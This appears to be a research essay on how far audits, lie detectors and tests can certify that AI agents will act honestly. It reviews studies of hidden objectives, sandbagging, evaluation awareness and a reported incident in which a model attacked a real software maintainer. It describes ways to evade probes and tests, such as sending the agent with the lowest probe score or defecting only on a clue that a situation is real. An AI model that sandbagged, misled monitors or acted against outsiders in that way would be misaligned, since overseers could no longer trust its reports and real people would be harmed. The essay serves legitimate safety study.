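In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. Under the terms reported in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The terms do not let Anthropic veto METR's reports, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories, including customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction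 was justified.

A report from the following month shows that readers may see much less evidence than the inspector did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

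In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

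Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about what an assessor can see. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

| | Terms of Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Models | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Other evidence | The models' raw written reasoning, some internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
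| Further access | Transluce can ask, and OpenAI decides |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve them |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Full report | Goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These disclosures let readers treat a clean report as weaker evidence when the assessor could not examine something. The unpublished results are a more serious gap for anyone dealing with an internal-only model.

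Critics also question whether the assessors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and holds only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for their work.

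An intermediary's independence matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose its inspection flags 80% of dishonest agents and 10% of honest ones, but with probability k it clears the agent whatever it finds, out of friendship, pressure or carelessness. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates then shrinks from 70 percentage points to 70(1 − k). If only one side of the dataset exchange relies on these reports, the gap has to be at least 33 points to deter cheating, so k can be as high as 52%. But if a company could lose 100 times what it stands to gain and half of all agents are dishonest, k must be below 1%, even if the inspection itself never makes a mistake.

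The current assessors are also studying different questions from those a trading partner would ask. METR studied the speed of AI research at Anthropic, Transluce is studying OpenAI's tests, and Apollo Research is looking for models that try to undermine their own safety controls. None of these projects is designed to predict whether a customer's agent will honour a particular bargain after the customer has added its own instructions and tools. An assessor could help by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the weights it tested. Firm A could then use proofs like FlashProve's to check that firm B's agent runs on the same model, but it would still have to inspect everything B had added.

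## How accurate are present audits and interpretability tools?

Present tools are accurate enough to deter some dishonest agents from cheating in the dataset exchange, but they are almost useless against others. One recent detector caught 94% of a model's lies about its hidden goal while wrongly flagging 3% of honest answers. The same method caught only 5% of lies from a model with a different secret, and a firm that wanted to cheat would send an agent like that one.

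To measure the accuracy of audits, researchers train test models to have a hidden behaviour and give them to auditors who don't know what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise of this kind, published as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and others, 2025). The test model aimed to exploit flaws in how training scores a model, known as reward hacking, and had learned to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a detection rate of 75%, because all four teams examined the same model. The exercise also included no honest models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors wrongly accuse one.

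### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that handles only the known test cases and presenting it as a complete solution.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model and change its instructions, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. When its budget ran out, it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any were right. The agent audited each test model 16 times with each tool.

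| Extra tool | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal activity. In text completion, the model continues raw text, such as the opening of a memo. In the second method, it writes what a user might say next, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that the auditor has begun. All three can draw out things that the model has learned not to say as an assistant. They worked well only when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because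 in two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the auditor never tried it.

### Why internal tools helped on some models and not others

Five of the tools used the test model's internal activity. For example, a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into features that people can label, and an activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. How much these tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the test model.

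The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 40,000 invented documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. They provoked confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Half the models received a stronger form of this training, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

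| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The gain in the first row probably occurs because a model trained on descriptions of its behaviour carries traces of those descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and others, who found that simple interpretability methods could reveal the training data of some such models. A model trained only to perform a behaviour may carry fewer such traces.

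One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about regulating AI. On the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But an auditor can fail to understand the right evidence even when a tool produces it. On the model that cheated at programming tasks, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty misled the auditor, who wasted time on faults that the models often admitted to but didn't have.

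Training against confession mattered much less for models that had learned from documents. The best tool still found the behaviour in 82.6% of audits after the stronger training, compared with 86.6% after the weaker. Among models that had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training, the tools succeeded on average in 22.2% of audits, and none beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. This is a problem for inspectors, because a firm that wanted to hide a behaviour could train its model the same way.

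### Success in AuditBench is not a detection rate

An audit counted as a success if any one of ten guesses was right. The auditor's instructions also stated that someone had planted a behaviour, and all 56 models had one. Sheshadri and colleagues report no audits of clean models, so the benchmark provides no false-alarm rate. An auditor with the same instructions would probably list suspicions about an honest model too. If firm A treated every such list as a flag, it would flag nearly every agent it inspected.

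Suppose, generously, that an audit based on the best tool would flag 58% of dishonest agents. The earlier calculation showed that when only one side inspects in the dataset exchange, deterring cheating requires a detection rate at least 33 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. The audit would therefore deter cheating only if it flagged no more than about 25% of honest agents. If its detection rate were 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, it could not deter cheating even if it never flagged an honest agent.

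A stronger auditor would probably do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by present standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help to use the same tools well.

### Honest models that look dishonest

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could avoid accusing honest models of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of their abilities. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless their input contained a password or another trigger. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 hours of working time to decide which models were sandbagging, and later another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

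| | Sandbaggers flagged | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In both rounds the auditors flagged a larger share of honest models than of sandbaggers, so they did worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate error rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of which came from an earlier trial. The auditors may also have overstated their suspicions, because the rules required at least 90% confidence in any model they called a sandbagger.

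The auditors' errors are more informative than the score. After the first round, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Cedar was a sandbagger that had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. The auditors were also 95% confident that Yew, an honest model, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it performed worse than they expected for its size.

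The auditors also used probes, small classifiers trained in this case to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes consistently gave Cedar high scores, but they also reacted to one honest model's habitual double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. In the earlier trial, where the models were simpler and the honest ones had no such habits, the auditors flagged no honest models. Honest trading agents from many developers will also have odd habits, although nobody will have chosen those habits to mislead an inspector.

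In the second round, the auditors got useful evidence by training a model on a single correct solution from a test and measuring how much its score rose. Cedar's scores rose so sharply that they confidently flagged it as a sandbagger. They ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagger's weak subject. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised that score by about 35 points. But a model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on one of its tests, which helped keep it under suspicion.

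The method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, since it restored both sandbaggers to full performance. If Bobble let Alice run a retrained copy of its AI, she would no longer need to know whether the original was dishonest. She would still need an example of correct behaviour on the same kind of task, because training on other tasks did not work against the model that underperformed on only one task. This option isn't available in the dataset exchange, because firm B runs its own agent.

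### Asking the agent and checking for a lie

Audits like these search for a behaviour that the auditor cannot name in advance. In the dataset exchange, firm A knows what it is worried about, so it could ask B's agent whether it intends to send a worthless file. Firm A would then need a way to tell whether the agent was lying.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors. They first checked seven existing families of test models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, but it may also have come to believe the claim, or be repeating it without believing or disbelieving it. In the last two cases, a detector is correct to find no lie.

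Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models that deny a belief but state it in their written reasoning. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the detector classifies as honest. Doubling this figure and subtracting 100% gives d − f, the gap that matters in the dataset exchange.

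| Detector | What it examines | Balanced accuracy | d − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions | 50% | 0 points |
| Standard probe | Internal activity during the answer | 52% | 4 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity as the model says whether it lied | 65% | 30 |
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning and its answer | 82% | 64 |

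By this measure, only the judge that reads the model's reasoning clears the 33-point threshold, and the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. An agent that lied without writing down its plan would be harder for this judge to catch.

The other three detectors had scored between 81% and 85% when the researchers merely instructed the original models to lie. Across 31 models in that setting, all four detectors also tended to do better on more capable ones, which is encouraging. It is unknown whether this also holds for lies that come from training.

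Part of the trouble was deciding how high a score should count as a lie. The standard probe scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time, but the cut-off that suited ordinary conversations was wrong for these models. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the cut-off in an earlier study by Apollo Research. That study had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure is 73.2%. If half of all agents are dishonest, a cleared agent is about 25 times as likely to be honest as dishonest under the original figures, but only 3.7 times as likely under the corrected ones, slightly below the 4 to 1 odds that Alice needs.

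### Better probes for hidden goals

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) obtained much better results on seven of the same kinds of test model. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the speaker had reason to know was false. Almost none of these came from the models under test. The probe also took input from several layers of the network and many words at once, whereas the earlier probes used a single layer.

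The researchers asked each test model whether it had a particular hidden goal, which was sometimes its own and sometimes a different model's. They removed the written reasoning from the transcripts so that lying and honest denials looked alike. They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of this model's lies, with 3% false alarms. The table gives the probe's results on all eight models, using a separate cut-off for each that allows at most 2% false alarms.

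| Hidden behaviour | Lies caught |
|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 94% |
| Avoids giving help that could harm animals | 50% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 48% |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | 42% |
| Invents references on AI safety | 37% |
| Assumes that the user is a man | 25% |
| Presents itself favourably in comparisons | 17% |
| Underperforms at mathematics in English | 5% |

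The median is 40%. The probe did much better on another common measure, the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, which was between 81% and 99.7% for every model except the last. On the model that avoids harming animals, for example, this chance was 94%, but the probe caught only half the lies. Many lies scored higher than a typical honest answer but not higher than the most suspicious honest answers, which set the cut-off.

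Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, in which they asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This caught a median of 39% of lies, compared with 43% for an activation oracle. The methods failed on different models, so an inspector might gain by combining them. But none of the three caught more than 6% of the lies about mathematics, so flagging everything that at least one of them flagged would catch at most 17% of those lies.

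The researchers suspect that the mathematics model did not clearly believe it had the goal when they asked about it. When they first gave it a mathematics problem, so that the conversation already contained an example of its underperformance, the chance that the probe ranked a lie above an honest answer rose from 63% to 93%. An inspector could likewise run a trial exchange before asking the agent about its plans. This could help even if the inspector could not tell whether the agent had cheated in the trial.

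### What counts as a lie?

These results depend on the test models really lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It mainly concerns strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing something equally simple. To tell the difference, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about its target.

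A model may also treat a test as fiction. In one common test, the model is given the role of a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. It is doubtful whether a character's lie in a story is an attempt to deceive anyone.

Finally, a prompt meant to make a model lie can change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade otherwise. They concluded that its claim to be Qwen was probably sincere. Extra training doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to check whether the model acquired the belief they intended.

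*Telling FIBS* answers part of this critique. Its probes look for statements that the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive, which is one of the workarounds Smith and colleagues considered. The labels for the Bird Labs model are also unusually clear. In answers to questions about graphics chips, the model recommended the company to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159, and to customers on the free plan 0 times out of 159. It denied the goal to both groups, so the same denial is a lie to enterprise customers and arguably true for free-plan customers, although only one line of the model's instructions differs.

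But Hollinsworth and colleagues still relied on written reasoning to confirm the lies, and kept only those that a monitor could recognise from that reasoning. They removed it before running the probe on the transcript, so the probe had no access to the written plan. The probe may still work less well on models that never put such a plan into words. The test models also learned from examples to conceal their goals, so the results provide little evidence about a model that decides to deceive for reasons of its own.

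The distinction between strategy and reflex matters less to a trading partner than to Smith and colleagues. Firm A loses the same amount whether B's agent cheats by design or by habit. But a lie detector could miss an agent that cheats by habit, because the agent may not believe that it will cheat. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is too unaware of it to report it honestly.

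### Measured accuracy and required accuracy

The next table compares the FIBS probe with the thresholds derived earlier. The last column assumes that half of all agents are honest before inspection.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d − f | Odds that a cleared agent is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test model | 94% | 3% | 91 points | 16 to 1 |
| Median | 40% | 2% | 38 points | 1.6 to 1 |
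| Worst test model | 5% | 2% | 3 points | about even |
| Needed in the dataset exchange | | | 33 points | |
| Needed by Alice (loss 4 times the gain) | | | | 4 to 1 |
| Needed if the loss is 100 times the gain | | | | 100 to 1 |

On its best test model, the probe is easily accurate enough for both the dataset exchange and Alice's decision. When the possible loss is 100 times the gain, it is accurate enough only if at least 86% of agents are honest to begin with. The median result would be just enough to deter cheating in the dataset exchange, and the results on five of the eight models would also be enough. The median result would help Alice only a little. Without an inspection, she should hand over her savings if more than 80% of assistants are honest, and a clean inspection lowers this threshold to 71%.

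These comparisons treat the share of lies caught as the share of dishonest agents caught, which is right only if the inspector asks a single question. Asking more questions could catch many more dishonest agents. Suppose the inspector asks ten questions and flags an agent if the probe reacts to at least two answers. If the probe's errors were independent from one answer to the next, the median share of dishonest agents caught would rise from 40% to 95%, and the inspector would still flag under 2% of honest agents. The lowest share would rise only from 5% to 9%.

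However, as with repeated inspections, the errors are probably not independent, because all ten answers come from the same agent. Asking more questions won't clear an honest agent whose phrasing always triggers the probe, like the model with the double negatives, or catch an agent that sincerely believes its denials.

Researchers would need many more test models to show that an inspection is good enough for high stakes. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the inspection can miss at most about 0.9% of dishonest agents. Showing this with 95% confidence would require catching about 330 different dishonest agents in a row, drawn from the same mix that the inspector will face. Even a perfect score on AuditBench's 56 models would show only that the miss rate was probably below about 5%. Thousands of lies from eight models can't replace this variety, because one model's lies are weak evidence of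 how another would conceal a plan.

### An agent built to pass

If firms design dishonest agents to pass inspection, those agents will not resemble the test models. None of these studies trained its models directly against the detectors that examine internal activity. Taylor and colleagues forbade such training, although they cite earlier work showing that it can hide deception from probes. The closest evidence comes from AuditBench, whose models learned only to avoid confessing in conversation. With the stronger form of this training, internal tools did more harm than good.

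A firm may be able to evade a detector without training against it. Hollinsworth and colleagues published their data and code, so firm B could build twenty dishonest agents, run the probe on each, and send the one with the lowest score. The relevant detection rate would then be close to the worst result in the table, where d − f is 3 points, and firm B would gain by cheating.

Firm B could also arrange for the agent to have no plan to cheat during the inspection. When Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned the Bird Labs model as a free customer, the probe flagged 2% of its denials, no more than it would flag among honest answers. They suggest that in this role the model may really believe it has no hidden goal. If so, even a perfect lie detector would clear it, and changing one line of its instructions would bring the goal back. Firm A would therefore have to question the agent under the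 exact instructions it will have in the deal, and even then the agent might recognise the test.

Some real agents may be easier to catch than the test models. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers learned to underperform directly, without having to reason about it. An agent that worked out for itself when to cheat might leave evidence in its written reasoning. Such evidence would help most in catching agents whose developers didn't intend them to be dishonest, since a firm that cheats on purpose can train its agent as Taylor and colleagues did.

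An inspector can make screening harder by keeping some detectors secret. Taylor and colleagues forbade training against internal detectors with this situation in mind. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because inspection deters only firms that believe it works, and a firm can't check the error rates of a detector it has never seen. A trusted intermediary could test the secret detector on models supplied by both firms and publish only the error rates. The firms would then know how likely a cheat was to be caught, but not how to build a model that would pass.

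## Can inspection certify a new, high-stakes decision made only once?

No current inspection method can certify that an AI agent will make such a decision honestly. Tests and audits can only raise the probability that it will. A mathematical proof can rule out some harmful actions completely, but only those that someone can describe precisely in advance.

Suppose Alice sells a business for $100 million and considers letting Bobble's AI assistant move the money into a trust. Using the assistant instead of a bank would save her $100,000, but the assistant could steal the whole sum. Her possible loss is 1,000 times her gain, so she needs to be about 99.9% sure it will be honest.

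The assistant has never handled this much money, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do. Alice can't punish a theft by refusing later deals, because she doesn't plan any. The assistant may also be able to tell that the transfer is real, for example from a bank confirmation that would be hard for a tester to fake.

### What a clean series of tests shows

Suppose Alice stages n independent practice transfers and the assistant is honest in all of them. If it steals with probability p each time, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An assistant with a higher rate of stealing would have had a more than 95% chance of stealing at least once, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

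| Tests passed without a theft | 95% upper bound on the rate of stealing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Alice would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one theft in 1,000. Even then, the probability that this assistant is honest depends on the base rate.

The bound also applies only to situations like those she tested. She learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one practice transfer than from a thousand different transfers. And the bound is an average over situations, so it can hide a rare but certain failure. Suppose the assistant always steals in one kind of situation that makes up one in 10,000 of the cases Alice draws her tests from. It will pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, but it will steal her money if her real transfer is of that kind.

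### A game with 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses

So far, we have assumed that the assistant steals at a fixed rate, but a capable AI might take the tests into account when choosing how often to misbehave. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* examines this possibility with a coding assistant. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it detects no sabotage, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would prefer to write code with security holes once it is in use.

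| Type of misaligned AI | Rate of defecting in tests | Chance of passing | Average defections in use, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at a fixed rate of 1% | 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Always recognises tests | 0 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Never recognises tests | about 0.1% | 37% | 10 |

The first row is the naive case. An AI that defects 1% of the time almost never passes all 1,000 tests, so a clean result reduces the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

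In the second row, the AI behaves perfectly in every test and defects every time in use. The company learns nothing from a pass, so the odds stay even. Far simpler machines have also behaved differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then began rejecting them months later. Such deception can also arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others.

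The AI in the third row has to defect at the same rate in tests and in use, like the savings assistant whose memory Alice wiped after each test. Its best rate is 1 in 1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and an average of 10 defections if it passes. Including the times it fails, it averages 3.7 defections. This average would fall to 2.7 at double the rate and to 3.0 at half the rate.

In the third case, if half of all assistants were misaligned and none could recognise a test, an assistant that passed 1,000 tests would have a 27% chance of being misaligned. But a misaligned assistant would steal only 0.1% of the time, so the overall risk to Alice's single transfer would be about 1 in 3,700, well within what she can accept. Testing can therefore work for a decision made only once, but it is difficult to make sure that the AI can't tell that decision from the tests.

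These figures are for a misaligned AI that gains nothing from being honest in use. If it does gain something, enough tests can deter it completely. The number needed is the extra gain from cheating divided by the gain from honesty, which is why five tests were enough to protect Alice's savings. If Bobble would earn a $100,000 fee from an honest transfer and $100 million from a theft, deterring it would take 999 tests. Deterrence again requires Alice to commit to rejecting any assistant that fails even once.

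### Why more tests may not help

The paper also considers an AI that can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. Some situations contain a clue that could appear only in a test, some contain one that could appear only in real use, and the rest contain no useful clue. A misaligned AI will behave well when it knows it is in a test and defect when it knows the situation is real, but it still has to decide what to do when it sees no clue.

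Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice's real transfer contains a clue that no test could contain. A misaligned assistant can steal only when it sees the clue and behave well otherwise. It will then pass every test and have a 10% chance of stealing in the real transfer. If half of all assistants are misaligned, Alice faces a 5% risk of theft, however many tests she runs.

More tests can make waiting for the clue more attractive. If the AI gains nothing from honest use and can never recognize a test as a test, waiting is its best strategy once the chance of seeing the clue in real use exceeds 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a chance of just over 0.1% is enough. If the chance is 10%, Alice learns nothing from running more than about nine tests.

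The opposite can happen if tests often contain clues that they are tests, but real use rarely contains such clues. When the AI sees no clue, it can infer that the situation is probably real, and defect. Only tests without clues might then reveal the defection. If 99% of Alice's 1,000 tests are recognisable, only about ten could expose a theft.

A high-stakes decision is more likely to resemble the first case, because large sums and unusual powers are hard to stage convincingly. Someone could also plant the clue on purpose, as with the secret key to a backdoor. A partner who sees only the tests cannot detect that an AI system steals in response to such a clue, so the tests cannot deter the theft.

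Alice may also be unable to recognise every kind of harm. If an assistant chose trust terms that quietly benefit Bobble, she might mistake this for poor judgement or not notice at all. The assistant could then do this in every test and still pass.

The paper presents these models as simple illustrations of what a capable, strategic AI could do. Whether current AI systems can do the same depends partly on how well they recognise when they are being tested.

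### Can current models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. Each model was shown 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. A model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' closed-source families. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and later models would probably do better.

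Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, provided it answers honestly. They did not test that assumption, and a model planning to cheat in real use would have a reason to hide its ability. The score is also an average over all the records. In the game, a misaligned AI needs only an occasional conclusive clue, so it could be dangerous even with a mediocre average.

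Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model has significant evaluation awareness and does not always verbalise it.

When auditing a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was aware of being tested. A judge model then scored how closely those signs were connected to what Mythos 5.2 did. The signs were tied to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, Alice could not correct the audit results for test awareness.

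In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If the difference holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

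### Replays of a real attack

In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that its target was part of a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

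In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied what would have made Mythos 5 hold back. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, and inserted up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue from there, with a simulator standing in for the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

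With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued attacking at the same rate. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. They note that such instructions would normally come from the user or the operator, not from a summary of earlier work, so a direct order might have had more effect.

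An inspector who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would therefore often have cleared the model. A lie detector might not have helped, because the model may have answered sincerely and then acted differently. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did was small or absent when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

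Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the errors always favoured carrying on with the task. A model may therefore fail to take care despite evidence that a decision is real, even if it understands that evidence when asked.

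The replays reproduced the attack, which shows that tests can catch this kind of failure. But the researchers started from a record of the real event, and no such record exists for a decision nobody has made yet.

They also ran models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on Opus 5.5's rate is 1%, or somewhat higher because each scenario appeared three times. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network.

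Anthropic expresses its safety conclusions as likelihoods. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls undiscovered severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of this judgement. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

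### Reading internal signs of test recognition

One reply is that inspectors could look inside the model to see whether it recognises a test, and then remove that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) provides evidence for the first step. Simple classifiers that read the internal activity of open models ranked tests as more test-like than real use up to 86% of the time.

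Researchers can also alter this activity to see what changes. In the same work, pushing a version of Llama 3.1 towards treating a situation as a test raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards treating the situation as real use made it safer. Another model changed in the opposite direction. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B reduced its self-preservation bias rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing the awareness left the rate almost unchanged, which suggests the model had not been hiding the bias in the original test.

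Alice could rely on this method only if inspectors showed that they had removed all of the model's test recognition and that the altered model behaves as the original would in the real transfer. Even then, the method would not expose an assistant that waits for proof that a transfer is real, because it may have no thought during a test that it is being tested, and so inspectors would have nothing to find. They would have to make it believe the transfer was real, and the replays show that supplying the facts may not be enough.

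A monitor could instead watch the assistant during the real transfer and stop it if its internal activity differed from what inspectors saw in the tests. Inspectors wouldn't need to know the clue in advance. But if half of assistants are dishonest, Alice would need the monitor to catch about 99.9% of the dishonest ones, and present lie detectors miss far more than 0.1%. Reading an assistant's internal activity can justify more confidence in its honesty, but it can't certify the decision.

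### Making tests indistinguishable from use

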